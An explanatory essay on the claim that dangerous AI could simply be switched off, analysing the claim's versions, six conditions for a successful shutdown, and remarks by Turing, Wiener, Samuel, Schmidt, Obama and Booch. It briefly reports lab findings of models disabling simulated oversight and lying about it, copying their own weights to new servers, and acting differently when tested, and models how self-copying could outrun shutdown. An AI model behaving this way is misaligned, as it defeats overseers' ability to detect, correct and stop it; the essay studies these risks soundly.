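# Public figures who said dangerous AI could simply be switched off, and how critics answered

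## What the off-switch reply claims and assumes

The off-switch reply is the claim that AI poses no grave danger because people could turn it off or unplug it. Scientists, executives and politicians have given this reply since the 1950s in answer to warnings that machines might escape human control. Barack Obama, then President of the United States, joked in 2016 that somebody should stay close to the power cord of an advanced AI system, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2023 that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the reply a natural objection to the view that AI threatens humanity's survival, and gives the usual rejoinder that shutting a system down may be harder than it looks.

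The dispute is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it somewhat more widely, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could even lead to human extinction. The report also distinguishes a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control over important decisions. An off switch is of little use in that case, because the people who would have to press it depend on the system.

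Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The off-switch reply may be sound for a chatbot but fail for a superintelligence, so a speaker thinking of chatbots can easily talk past a critic thinking of superintelligence. The argument also involves two kinds of system that already exist, AI agents and open-weight models. An AI agent pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), so it can act on other machines while nobody is watching. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, so the developer can switch off its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

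### Four versions of the reply

The off-switch reply can be divided into four versions, each based on a different claim. The power version is that the machine depends on power that people control. The warning version is that people would notice trouble in time. The motive version is that a machine has no reason to resist, because the urge to survive or dominate belongs to living things. The restraint version is that nobody would build an unsafe system, or keep one running. A single answer may combine several versions. For example, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun mentioned the switch, called fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and advised simply not building a system that proves unsafe.

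The power version is right that a shutdown is physically possible, because every AI system runs on chips that need electricity. But it does not show that anybody will know when to shut a system down, so a speaker who relies on the power version also relies, usually without saying so, on the warning version. Obama's joke relied on both. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, reproduced the exchange, in which somebody sees the danger about to happen and pulls the cord.

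If the motive version were correct, the problem would be much easier, because a machine indifferent to being switched off would not resist. Critics have mostly answered that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with its main goal. Thorstad doubts that this is enough, arguing that staying on may help a system with one of its goals without serving everything it values, which could include human welfare. But even a machine with no wish to survive could resist shutdown on someone else's behalf. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, either from malice or from a belief that people should have less control.

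The restraint version is a claim about companies and governments rather than machines. If they reliably refused to run unsafe systems, there would be few emergencies to shut down. But they would have to recognise an unsafe system before running it, and tests can miss one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which lets them behave differently in tests than in use. Businesses that deploy AI may also face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. These problems don't prove that restraint would fail, but the restraint version needs evidence about incentives and testing, which the existence of a plug doesn't provide.

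Critics who answer one version of the reply often leave the others untouched. Showing that a capable machine would have reason to avoid being switched off answers the motive version, but it does not show that people could not unplug the machine. Showing that copies could spread across thousands of computers answers the power version, but a defender may still say that people would notice long before the copies spread that far. Thorstad, for example, asks whether designers can make an AI agent that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and is otherwise good at its work. Even a complete solution would leave open whether people would see the need for a request or agree on who should make it.

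### Six conditions for a successful shutdown

Once a dangerous system is running, an off switch ends the danger only if six things happen. Some depend mainly on what the system can do, and others on where it runs and who holds copies. The rest depend on whether people have the institutions, legal power and resolve to act.

1. Someone detects the danger. This concerns capability above all, because a system that can conceal its conduct is harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs"; some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Models that behaved in such ways typically failed at something basic, or researchers detected them, which is some comfort to a defender of the warning version for as long as it stays true.

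2. Someone identifies every machine involved. Here the issue is distribution. In the optimistic case that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) sets out, the system has reached only a few data centres, which are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case many copies run on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them all could be effectively impossible.

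3. People can reach all of those machines. This too is a matter of distribution, though it is a separate hurdle, since knowing where a computer stands does not give anyone access to it. It may be in another country, or belong to an owner who refuses to cooperate.

4. Somebody has the authority and the will to order the shutdown. This is human control in the plainest sense. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council that had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need that emerged was attribution: establishing who or what was behind the attack, so that officials could shape the international response. Will is a further difficulty. A hospital or bank that has built its daily work around a system loses that work when the system goes down, and its managers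 may prefer to wait for better evidence.

5. They act before the serious harm. Capability matters most here, because the time available depends on how fast the system works compared with the people who must decide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people and institutions can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still be effective. Cutting the power to a system that has already disabled an electricity grid does not bring the grid back.

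6. People keep the system from being restarted. This concerns both distribution and human control. One surviving copy of the parameters is enough to start again, and someone who profits from the system, or has grown attached to it, may want it back. A model might also preserve itself. In at least one laboratory study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model copied to new servers the code and parameters that researchers had presented as its own. The same assessment, from February 2026, was that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

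The list is much easier to satisfy for some kinds of system than for others. When one company runs a closed model in its own data centres, it knows where the machines are, can enter the building, and holds the only copies unless somebody has stolen one. The power version is strongest here. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* likewise treats shutting down a system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. An open-weight model removes most of these advantages. In either setting, owning the switch does not help anyone detect the danger or decide in time.

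### What follows when the conditions combine

All six conditions have to hold in the same emergency, so modest doubts about each of them accumulate. Suppose that each condition holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all six hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

Each 0.9 is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones did, so the multiplication does not assume that the conditions are independent. If each probability is 0.99 instead, the overall probability is about 0.94. If five stay at 0.9 and one drops to 0.5, it falls to about 0.30, so one weak condition can matter more than the strength of all the others.

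A defender of the off-switch reply could reasonably answer that people may get more than one try. If a failed attempt does no lasting harm and people can make a second, independent attempt, the shutdown fails only when both attempts fail. Each attempt fails with probability 0.47, so both fail with probability of about 0.22, and the chance of success rises to about 0.78. A third attempt on the same terms would raise it to about 0.90.

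The disagreement is then about whether those terms are realistic. If the first attempt failed because a hidden copy escaped notice, the next may well fail for the same reason. If a second attempt succeeds only one time in five after a first failure, the overall chance of success is about 0.63, not much better than with a single try. A failed attempt might also alert a capable system, or the people behind it, to the next one. On the other hand, many malfunctions are slow and clumsy, and operators who get three or four harmless tries at stopping one have good odds.

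These numbers illustrate the structure of the argument and are not estimates. Nobody has measured the six probabilities, and they would differ from one system to the next. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because this would obscure important differences between the ways a disaster could happen. The remaining 0.47 is the chance, under the assumed figures, that a shutdown fails once there is a system that needs stopping, not the probability of a catastrophe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control can happen only if a system has sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

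### Which statements count

A statement counts as the off-switch reply only if the speaker gives switching off, unplugging or shutting down AI as a reason not to worry. General scepticism about AI risk, such as the view that superintelligence is centuries away or that language models merely predict words, does not count. The statement must also be supported by a transcript, a recording or a reliable report, because a small change in wording can make a hope read as a guarantee.

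Statements that pass this test still differ in how much they commit the speaker to the off-switch claim. Some speakers use the switch as a premise in an argument that AI is safe, and the argument is weaker without it. Others mention it in passing, in an answer that would stand without it. A joke commits the speaker even less. The transcript of Obama's remark marks laughter directly after he mentions the power cord, and it would be unfair to read a theory of control into it. But a joke can still reassure an audience, particularly when a president makes it, and it can show what the speaker takes to be obvious. It is fair to examine what the joke assumes, but not to expect it to be as precise as a technical claim.

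The claim that a switch exists also differs from a proposal to build one. A kill switch is a shutdown mechanism that engineers build into a system or that the law requires. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses why people cannot simply unplug a dangerous AI and cites two such legal requirements. Before training a model covered by California's bill SB 1047, developers would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Such rules make sense only if an adequate means of control might otherwise be missing.

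Researchers who work on corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting, start from the same concern, though Thorstad argues that the proposed technical solutions make systems considerably worse at their tasks. A person who calls for a kill switch therefore usually shares the critics' worry and is not giving the off-switch reply. Someone gives that reply when they assume that people already have a working switch, or are certain to get one, and conclude that the danger is small.

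## Turing, Wiener and Samuel on switching machines off, 1951 to 1964

### Turing's remark about the power supply

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do (Turing, 1951). Even if people could keep such machines subservient, he said, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humans, but judged the danger from machines to be nearer. He thought it was remote but still a reason for anxiety, and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

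Turing accepted for the sake of argument that people could switch the machines off, but he still worried. He thought people would lose standing even if they kept control, and he didn't argue that the switch would fail. His remark therefore doesn't count as the off-switch reply, which treats the switch as a reason not to worry, although his phrase about turning off the power could be mistaken for it when quoted alone.

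The danger was also a side issue in the talk, in which Turing mainly argued that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. No recording of the broadcast survives, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, so the wording comes from his script. He did not explain how anyone would know which moments were strategic, a question that became central to the argument nine years later.

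### Wiener on speed and missing information

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by entirely rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People often took this belief to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interfere with it whenever they liked. That interpretation is close to the claim that dangerous AI could simply be switched off, though it does not mention a switch.

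Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but he objected that they might not understand it in time. Machines already worked far faster than people at some tasks, so an operator might understand what a machine had been doing only long after it had finished. He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can react and stop.

Wiener did not use symbols here, but his argument amounts to a condition on time. People keep control only if

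time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the machine < time until irreversible harm.

A better switch shortens only the time the machine takes to stop after someone presses it. A driver travelling at 100 kilometres an hour who needs 1.5 seconds to see an obstacle and press the brake covers about 42 metres before the brakes begin to act. Even perfect brakes will not prevent a crash if a wall comes into view 40 metres ahead.

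Speed was only part of the problem, because an operator with a working switch can also lack the information that would give him a reason to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. When a machine handles data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

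Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that a machine need not be fast to do harm before its owner switches it off. The owner programs the factory for maximum output, and it fills the warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He may be bankrupt by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has plenty of time to switch the factory off, but he doesn't know anything is wrong, and the factory is doing exactly what he asked.

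Wiener's evidence from existing machines was weaker. He noted that checkers programs could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and concluded that they had escaped their makers' fully effective control. That conclusion goes too far, since a losing programmer can still turn off the computer mid-game. The programs did show that a maker may be unable to foresee what a learning machine will do, even when its task is simple and its rules are fixed.

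Nuclear war worried Wiener most. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival, and nobody would have time for a second attempt. Wiener advised that anyone who starts a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt should be quite sure of the purpose they put into it.

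### Wiener's answer to "we can turn them off"

Wiener addressed the off-switch reply in the second edition of his book *Cybernetics* (1961). In a passage that Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that he had heard "again and again" that learning machines could bring no new dangers, "because we can turn them off when we feel like it." He doubted this, because people need information about whether the danger point has come to turn a machine off effectively, and building the machine does not guarantee that they will have it. He added that the speed of digital computers left people less time to notice the signs of danger and think them through.

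Wiener was answering the warning version of the reply. He did not deny that the switch would work, and his answer applies even if the machine does not resist. The passage shows that the reply was already familiar by 1961, but Wiener did not say which scientists or executives were using it.

A defender of the off switch could say that Wiener had shown only that people need better instruments. The switch would be useful again if alarms went off early enough, or if machines stopped by themselves when something broke. Wiener accepted part of this in *God and Golem, Inc.*, his short 1964 book about cybernetics and religion. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over if he found himself heading for a tree. He also thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were legitimate and useful against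 a danger that people understand. For example, a pump that is going to break down should empty itself rather than explode.

But the handle helps only because the passenger can see the tree, and the engineer can make the pump safe only because he knows it might explode. Wiener wrote that the fail-safe technique is of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised. It might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, but it was not sufficient. The same applies to alarms, since an engineer has to decide beforehand what should set one off.

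The book also explains when people keep control. They usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. Wiener called this a feedback process that "goes through us". If engineers build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, people lose the chance to turn back. On this account, being able to see and judge a machine's intermediate results matters more than having a switch. This is harder to provide than a switch, but practical for many machines.

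### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written the checkers program that Wiener discussed. In September 1960 he published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science*. It answered the argument about speed and information, which Wiener had not yet used as a direct reply to people who trusted the switch. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his central argument in extracts. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the sceptics, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in its quotation of Samuel.

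Samuel's argument concerns machines' motives and does not depend on being able to switch them off. It is a strong argument against the idea that machines might rebel. Wiener had himself invited readers to think of rebellion by comparing intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of Roman masters and warning that the machines' dominance was coming nearer.

Wiener's main argument, however, does not depend on a machine rebelling. The bottle factory in his example has no will and contains only what its owner put into it, but it still ruins him. Samuel's premise helps explain why, because a machine that only carries out its instructions will keep making bottles whether or not the owner still wants them. The genie was a poor target for the same reason. Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc* that he told stories of genies and magic wishes because magic grants what people literally ask for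 rather than what they intend.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes Wiener as writing in 1952 that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will" but of our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form. Samuel thought this more level-headed than Wiener's later views, which he complained showed an almost paranoid obsession with automation. But the bottle factory is a good example of human shortcomings in material form, so Wiener had changed less on this point than Samuel suggested.

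Samuel had a better argument about information, which Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune* magazine. Samuel thought programmers must understand a task at a higher level than the machine does before they can instruct it. He expected computers to modify their own rules, program other computers and even design more powerful ones, but only after people had shown them how. People's ability to control a mechanical brain would therefore grow along with their understanding of it. If that were right, nobody could build a machine too complicated for its makers to supervise, and Wiener's operator would usually know enough to act.

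Samuel gave his checkers program two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved how the program evaluated new ones. He knew exactly how both worked, yet the program soon beat him consistently. He explained that it used no technique unknown to people, but made in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine was not superior in any deep sense. But it also supports Wiener, because a person who understands the method but needs years to check the analysis cannot do so before the machine acts.

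Samuel's argument also had a philosophical weakness. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, came close to accepting the second. Burck reports that they argued people are no more or less determinate than computers, since genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterwards. On that view, tracing a machine's intentions to somebody else does not show that they are harmless. Samuel also referred to subsidiary intentions, which could cause trouble because a programmer may not foresee everything that follows from an instruction. Later critics argued that self-preservation could arise in this way.

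In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind by 1981, when he judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. Two decades of experience supported him, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not escaped anyone's control. But his confidence depended on a forecast as well as on his argument about will. He considered a machine that acts independently of people a very remote possibility, and guessed in 1964 that it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

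### Which conditions people had disputed by 1965

David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur L. Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, shared Wiener's worry about speed. In a *Science* article that Burck describes, they feared that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck answered that military and computer experts were already studying the problem, and that any company that handed its responsibilities to a machine would lose out to competitors. This version of the restraint reply is more convincing about companies, which can lose money and learn from it, than about nuclear war.

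In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This condition made human control depend partly on the machine's cooperation.

By then, Wiener had directly disputed two of the six conditions for a successful shutdown: that someone detects the danger, and that people act before the serious harm. The condition about authority and will had come up only indirectly. Johnson and Kobler thought that computers encouraged people to escape responsibility, and Wiener described a type of manager who admires machines partly because he can leave a dangerous decision to them. Such a manager might have the authority to switch a machine off but prefer not to be the one who does it.

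The other three conditions, which concern finding every machine, reaching it and preventing a restart, had hardly come up. A large computer of the time filled a room, and its owner knew where it was. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener described a way for machines to reproduce themselves, in which one device, fed with random electrical signals, could pass its pattern of behaviour to a second device capable of taking on any pattern. He thought copying errors might even allow a kind of evolution. He offered this as a comparison with biological reproduction, not as a way for a machine to survive being switched off. Copying across a network was not yet a practical concern either, since the first computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, were not connected until 1969.

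## Schmidt, Obama and Booch: the dismissals of 2016

By 2016, journalists were asking prominent people whether machines might take over. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a machine far cleverer than people could threaten humanity's existence. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, and that Bill Gates recommended it. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end mankind, and Elon Musk tweeted after reading Bostrom that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

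### Schmidt and the race to the last computer

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, dismissed fears of dangerous AI at the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm in June 2016. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* reports that he said Hawking and Musk were brilliant men but not computer scientists. He described the worry as computers becoming so smart that some bug makes them want to destroy people. "Don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" he asked. He then imagined people racing to switch computers off while the AI moved itself to others, until it reached the last one and nobody could turn it off. He called this a movie, and added that "the state of the earth currently does not support any of these scenarios."

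Schmidt's question combines the warning version of the off-switch reply with the power version. He raised an objection himself, that an AI might copy itself to other machines faster than people could switch them off. He claimed that this could not happen in the world as it was, so his argument depends on the word "currently". He did not claim that people could switch the machines off fast enough if it did happen.

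Schmidt was right about the AI of 2016. *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016) reported a talk at Columbia University that March in which Schmidt said that AI had reached a huge computational roadblock. He said that programs were very good at solving problems, but only after people had done the hard work of defining them, and that AlphaGo had taken teams of people two years to program. AlphaGo could choose a move in Go, but it had no means of renting a server or breaking into one.

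But Hawking and Musk were warning about future machines, and the state of the world in 2016 says little about those. Schmidt named no sign by which anyone could tell that his "currently" had run out. Once an AI can copy itself, the outcome of his race depends heavily on when people start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every running copy makes one new copy an hour and that people can shut down 1,000 machines an hour. If N copies are running at the start of an hour, the number left at the end is

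2N − 1,000,

which is smaller than N only if N is below 1,000. People who start when 900 copies are running will finish within four hours. If they start at 1,100, the number rises to 1,200, then to 1,400, and they never catch up. A single copy grows to 1,024 in ten hours, so they have slightly less than ten hours to notice. The ability to shut down ten times as many machines would give them only about three hours and 20 minutes more.

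In 2016 AI systems did not copy themselves from machine to machine, so people could have started shutting them down whenever they liked. The example also leaves out limits that would help people, such as a large model's need for specialised chips and the limited number of machines it could move to. Still, if copying is possible at all, "the humans would notice" is not enough, because they have to notice early.

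The appeal to credentials was the weakest part of Schmidt's answer. Lilly pointed out in *Google's Schmidt Claims Fears Of Killer Skynet AI Wiping Out Humans* that people who speak outside their speciality are not necessarily wrong. Some of the worried people were also computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, who published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* with Allan Dafoe in November 2016.

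Schmidt was more careful in print. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, published on 28 June 2016, he and Sebastian Thrun wrote that doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration" (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). Thrun was chairman of the online education company Udacity and had worked on self-driving cars. They argued that AI did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks for which it had many examples, and that no researcher wanted to be part of a Hollywood dystopia. The second argument is the restraint version of the reply. They added that Google and other companies were studying how to make sure people could interrupt an AI system whenever they needed to.

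That research does not fit well with Schmidt's answer in Stockholm. If engineers still have to work out how to interrupt a system reliably, people do not yet have the switch he assumed in his question. He and Thrun were closer here to proposing a kill switch than to saying one already existed.

Schmidt and Thrun also compared AI to electricity, which people had once thought too dangerous. But electricity became safe partly because engineers developed fuses and insulation, so the comparison is a better argument for safety work than for staying calm. Their other example was self-driving cars. When one car makes an error, they explained, all the cars learn from it, and new cars start with everything the earlier ones learned. This is an advantage, as they said, but the same process could send a fault to every car at once.

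In January 2016, Schmidt urged developers to establish practices that would minimise the risks of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2016). At Columbia he admitted that Google's leaders worried about AI in the hands of dictators. But he dismissed the idea of a takeover by the machines themselves more than once. Caltech's *Alphabet CEO Sees AI Helping Spur Scientific Discovery* quotes him on machines that modify themselves to become evil: "That's just a movie script." By December 2024, according to Confino's *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (2024), he was saying that people should think seriously about unplugging a system that starts to improve itself.

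### Obama, Ito and the power cord

Obama made his joke about the power cord in a conversation with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*. Dadich had asked about Musk and Bostrom's concern that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. The three talked for over an hour in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August 2016, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. MIT News dates the online publication to 12 October.

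According to the transcript from the Future of Humanity Institute, Obama began with the problem he considered more immediate. If a computer could play Go, he said, a program that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably close, and whoever had it first could bring down the market. Somebody might also give a self-teaching program the single job of penetrating the nuclear codes. He therefore told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile states and groups that could break into computer systems.

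Ito generally agreed, but noted that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. General AI means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. He thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that people could monitor when these happened. Obama replied that somebody would have to stay close to the power cord and pull it "right when you see it about to happen".

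Here "it" most naturally means the arrival of general AI, which Ito had just said people could see coming. On that reading, Obama was joking about pulling the plug before a dangerous system existed. This is more cautious than Schmidt's race, because people would not have to defeat a machine that was already resisting them. But they would have to recognise the last breakthrough when it came, and an advance can look minor until someone builds on it. In 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. It later became the basis of large language models.

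Obama's main conclusion, that a takeover was not yet much of a worry, did not depend on the cord. He had already argued that hostile users were the nearer danger. Shahzad reports in *Barrack Obama's Insightful Discussion With Joi Ito Brings A Whole New Light* that Obama also thought AI like that in *The Matrix* was a long way off. A White House report published that month likewise accepted the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016).

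At most, the joke implies that Obama believed people would see general AI coming and that somebody could stop it at that point. It doesn't imply that he thought people could switch off a superintelligence once it was running, or that they didn't need to prepare.

His serious remarks in the same interview suggest that he would have rejected both of those claims. In the part Schneier quoted, Obama said that the threat in cybersecurity was less like advancing tanks than like a worm getting into many vulnerable systems. He wanted something like a public health service, with early warning of outbreaks and quick procedures for responding, and thought this might also help with "the AI threats". A worm runs on thousands of machines with different owners, so pulling one power cord would not stop it. Obama also told Dadich that international norms and ways of verifying compliance were in their infancy,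 for AI as for cybersecurity.

A power cord also would not have helped with the danger that worried Obama most, a hostile group setting a program to work on the nuclear codes. The person closest to the power cord, in *Wired*'s terms, would be the attacker, who owns the computer and has no wish to unplug it. A comment on the LessWrong forum, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, similarly argues that even a perfect method of containing AI would not help if terrorists built a dangerous system and released it on purpose. Obama has since called for public oversight of AI, according to the Obama Foundation's *President Obama Calls for Public Oversight of AI, Warns of Disruption Ahead*.

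### Booch's argument before the plug

Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM Research, said dangerous AI could simply be switched off near the end of *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a ten-minute talk at TED@IBM. The talk was online by 17 February 2017. He probably gave it in the months before, since he mentions the TV series *Westworld*, which began in October 2016.

Booch wanted to put mission control inside a spacecraft bound for Mars, because a signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to get there and controllers in Houston could not help a crew in trouble quickly enough. For this he wanted an AI much like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but without the homicidal tendencies". He considered this hard but feasible. He wanted "a simple brain" that gave the illusion of intelligence, and had no interest in making a machine sentient. Engineers could already build systems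 that set goals and carried out plans, he said, but still had to learn how to give them an ethical foundation.

Booch responded to fears of such a machine first by recalling that people had also feared cars, telephones and writing. He allowed that those fears were partly true, but said the technologies had extended human experience. His main argument was that engineers teach an AI system rather than program it, and pass on their values as they do so. A system that learns a body of law, he said, also learns the sense of mercy and justice within that law. He would trust such a system at least as much as a well-trained person.

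He then argued that a lone attacker could not build such a system, because training it would take far more resources than an individual has. He also said it would not spread like a virus, appearing in a million places at the push of a button. Such systems were much larger, he said, and "we'll certainly see them coming."

Booch then turned to Bostrom. He said that "super knowing" is very different from "super doing". He argued that HAL threatened its crew only because it commanded every part of the ship, and that a superintelligence would need the same command over the whole world to pose such a threat. Nobody, he said, was building AI that controlled the weather or gave orders to "capricious, chaotic humans", and such an AI would also have to compete with human economies for resources. Finally, after asking the audience not to tell Siri, Apple's voice assistant, he said "we can always unplug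 them." The audience laughed, and Booch concluded that worrying about superintelligence was a dangerous distraction from problems such as the falling need for human labour.

Most of this was a fair description of the systems of 2016. Training the best ones was expensive, and they controlled little. The argument about values was already doubtful, however, because a system can learn the law without having the goal of obeying it, just as a fraudster can study tax law to get round it. Booch himself had said that engineers did not yet know how to build an ethical machine.

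Booch's best argument about future systems is the distinction between knowing and doing. A system that can only give advice is safer than one that controls machinery. But his own project shows why people would give up this protection. He wanted to put mission control inside the computer because that was useful, which would give the computer much of the power that made HAL dangerous. His point about resources is weaker, since a machine that competes with people for resources could harm them by taking what they need.

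The argument about lone attackers also depends on the premise that anyone with a powerful system must have paid to train it, but an attacker can use an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train.

Booch mentions unplugging last in the talk, and most of his case would stand without it. Emergency unplugging would matter only if the earlier steps of his argument had failed, leaving a system that has bad values and controls a great deal. Such a system would also be the hardest to unplug.

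The Mars mission is a good test of whether people can always pull the plug. Controllers in Houston would see a fault 13 minutes late, and their shutdown command would take another 13 minutes to arrive, for a total delay of 26 minutes plus the time they took to decide. A crew on board could act sooner but would lose its mission control. Booch also described a plan to land robots on Mars before any people arrived, which would leave nobody there to pull a plug. In the film, an astronaut disconnects HAL, but only after HAL has killed the rest of the crew.

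### How the three claims differ

| Speaker | Role | Exact claim | Version of the reply | Time horizon | Assumption about distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chairman of Alphabet | "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" | Warning and power | The present ("currently") | An AI cannot yet move itself from computer to computer |
| Barack Obama | President of the United States | "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" | Warning and power, as a joke | The moment before general AI arrives, which he thought was a long way off | One machine with one cord; elsewhere in the interview, many vulnerable systems |
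| Grady Booch | A chief scientist at IBM Research | "we can always unplug them" | Power, after arguments about values, visibility and limited access | Unlimited ("always") | A few large systems that cannot spread like a virus |

Booch's wording is the strongest because "always" covers every future system, although he delivered the line for a laugh. Schmidt's claim is narrower, but more of his argument depends on it. If people would not notice in time, his only remaining argument is about the present state of the world.

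All three assumed that people would detect the danger, the first of the six conditions for a successful shutdown. Only Schmidt discussed the second and third, finding and reaching every machine. None asked who would order a shutdown or what would prevent a restart.

### Replies at the time

Journalists answered Schmidt briefly. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* noted that Google was working on a kill switch even though Schmidt saw nothing to worry about, and ended with "Let's hope he's right." Business Insider and Lilly also mentioned this work, a paper by researchers at DeepMind and Oxford about a "big red button" for interrupting AI. The contrast was fair, but it does not prove Schmidt wrong, since a company can research a safeguard against a danger that its chairman considers remote.

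People who worried about superintelligence were pleased with Obama's interview. *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, listed it with the White House report under "a major development" and did not mention the power cord. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, chose the exchange containing the joke as one of two it found particularly interesting, and added no criticism. Ito said afterwards that he agreed with everything Obama had said. These readers probably cared more that a president had discussed Bostrom's ideas at all than that he had made one light remark.

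In September 2017, Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?* summarised Booch's talk, including his assurance about unplugging AI, and asked whether he was too optimistic.

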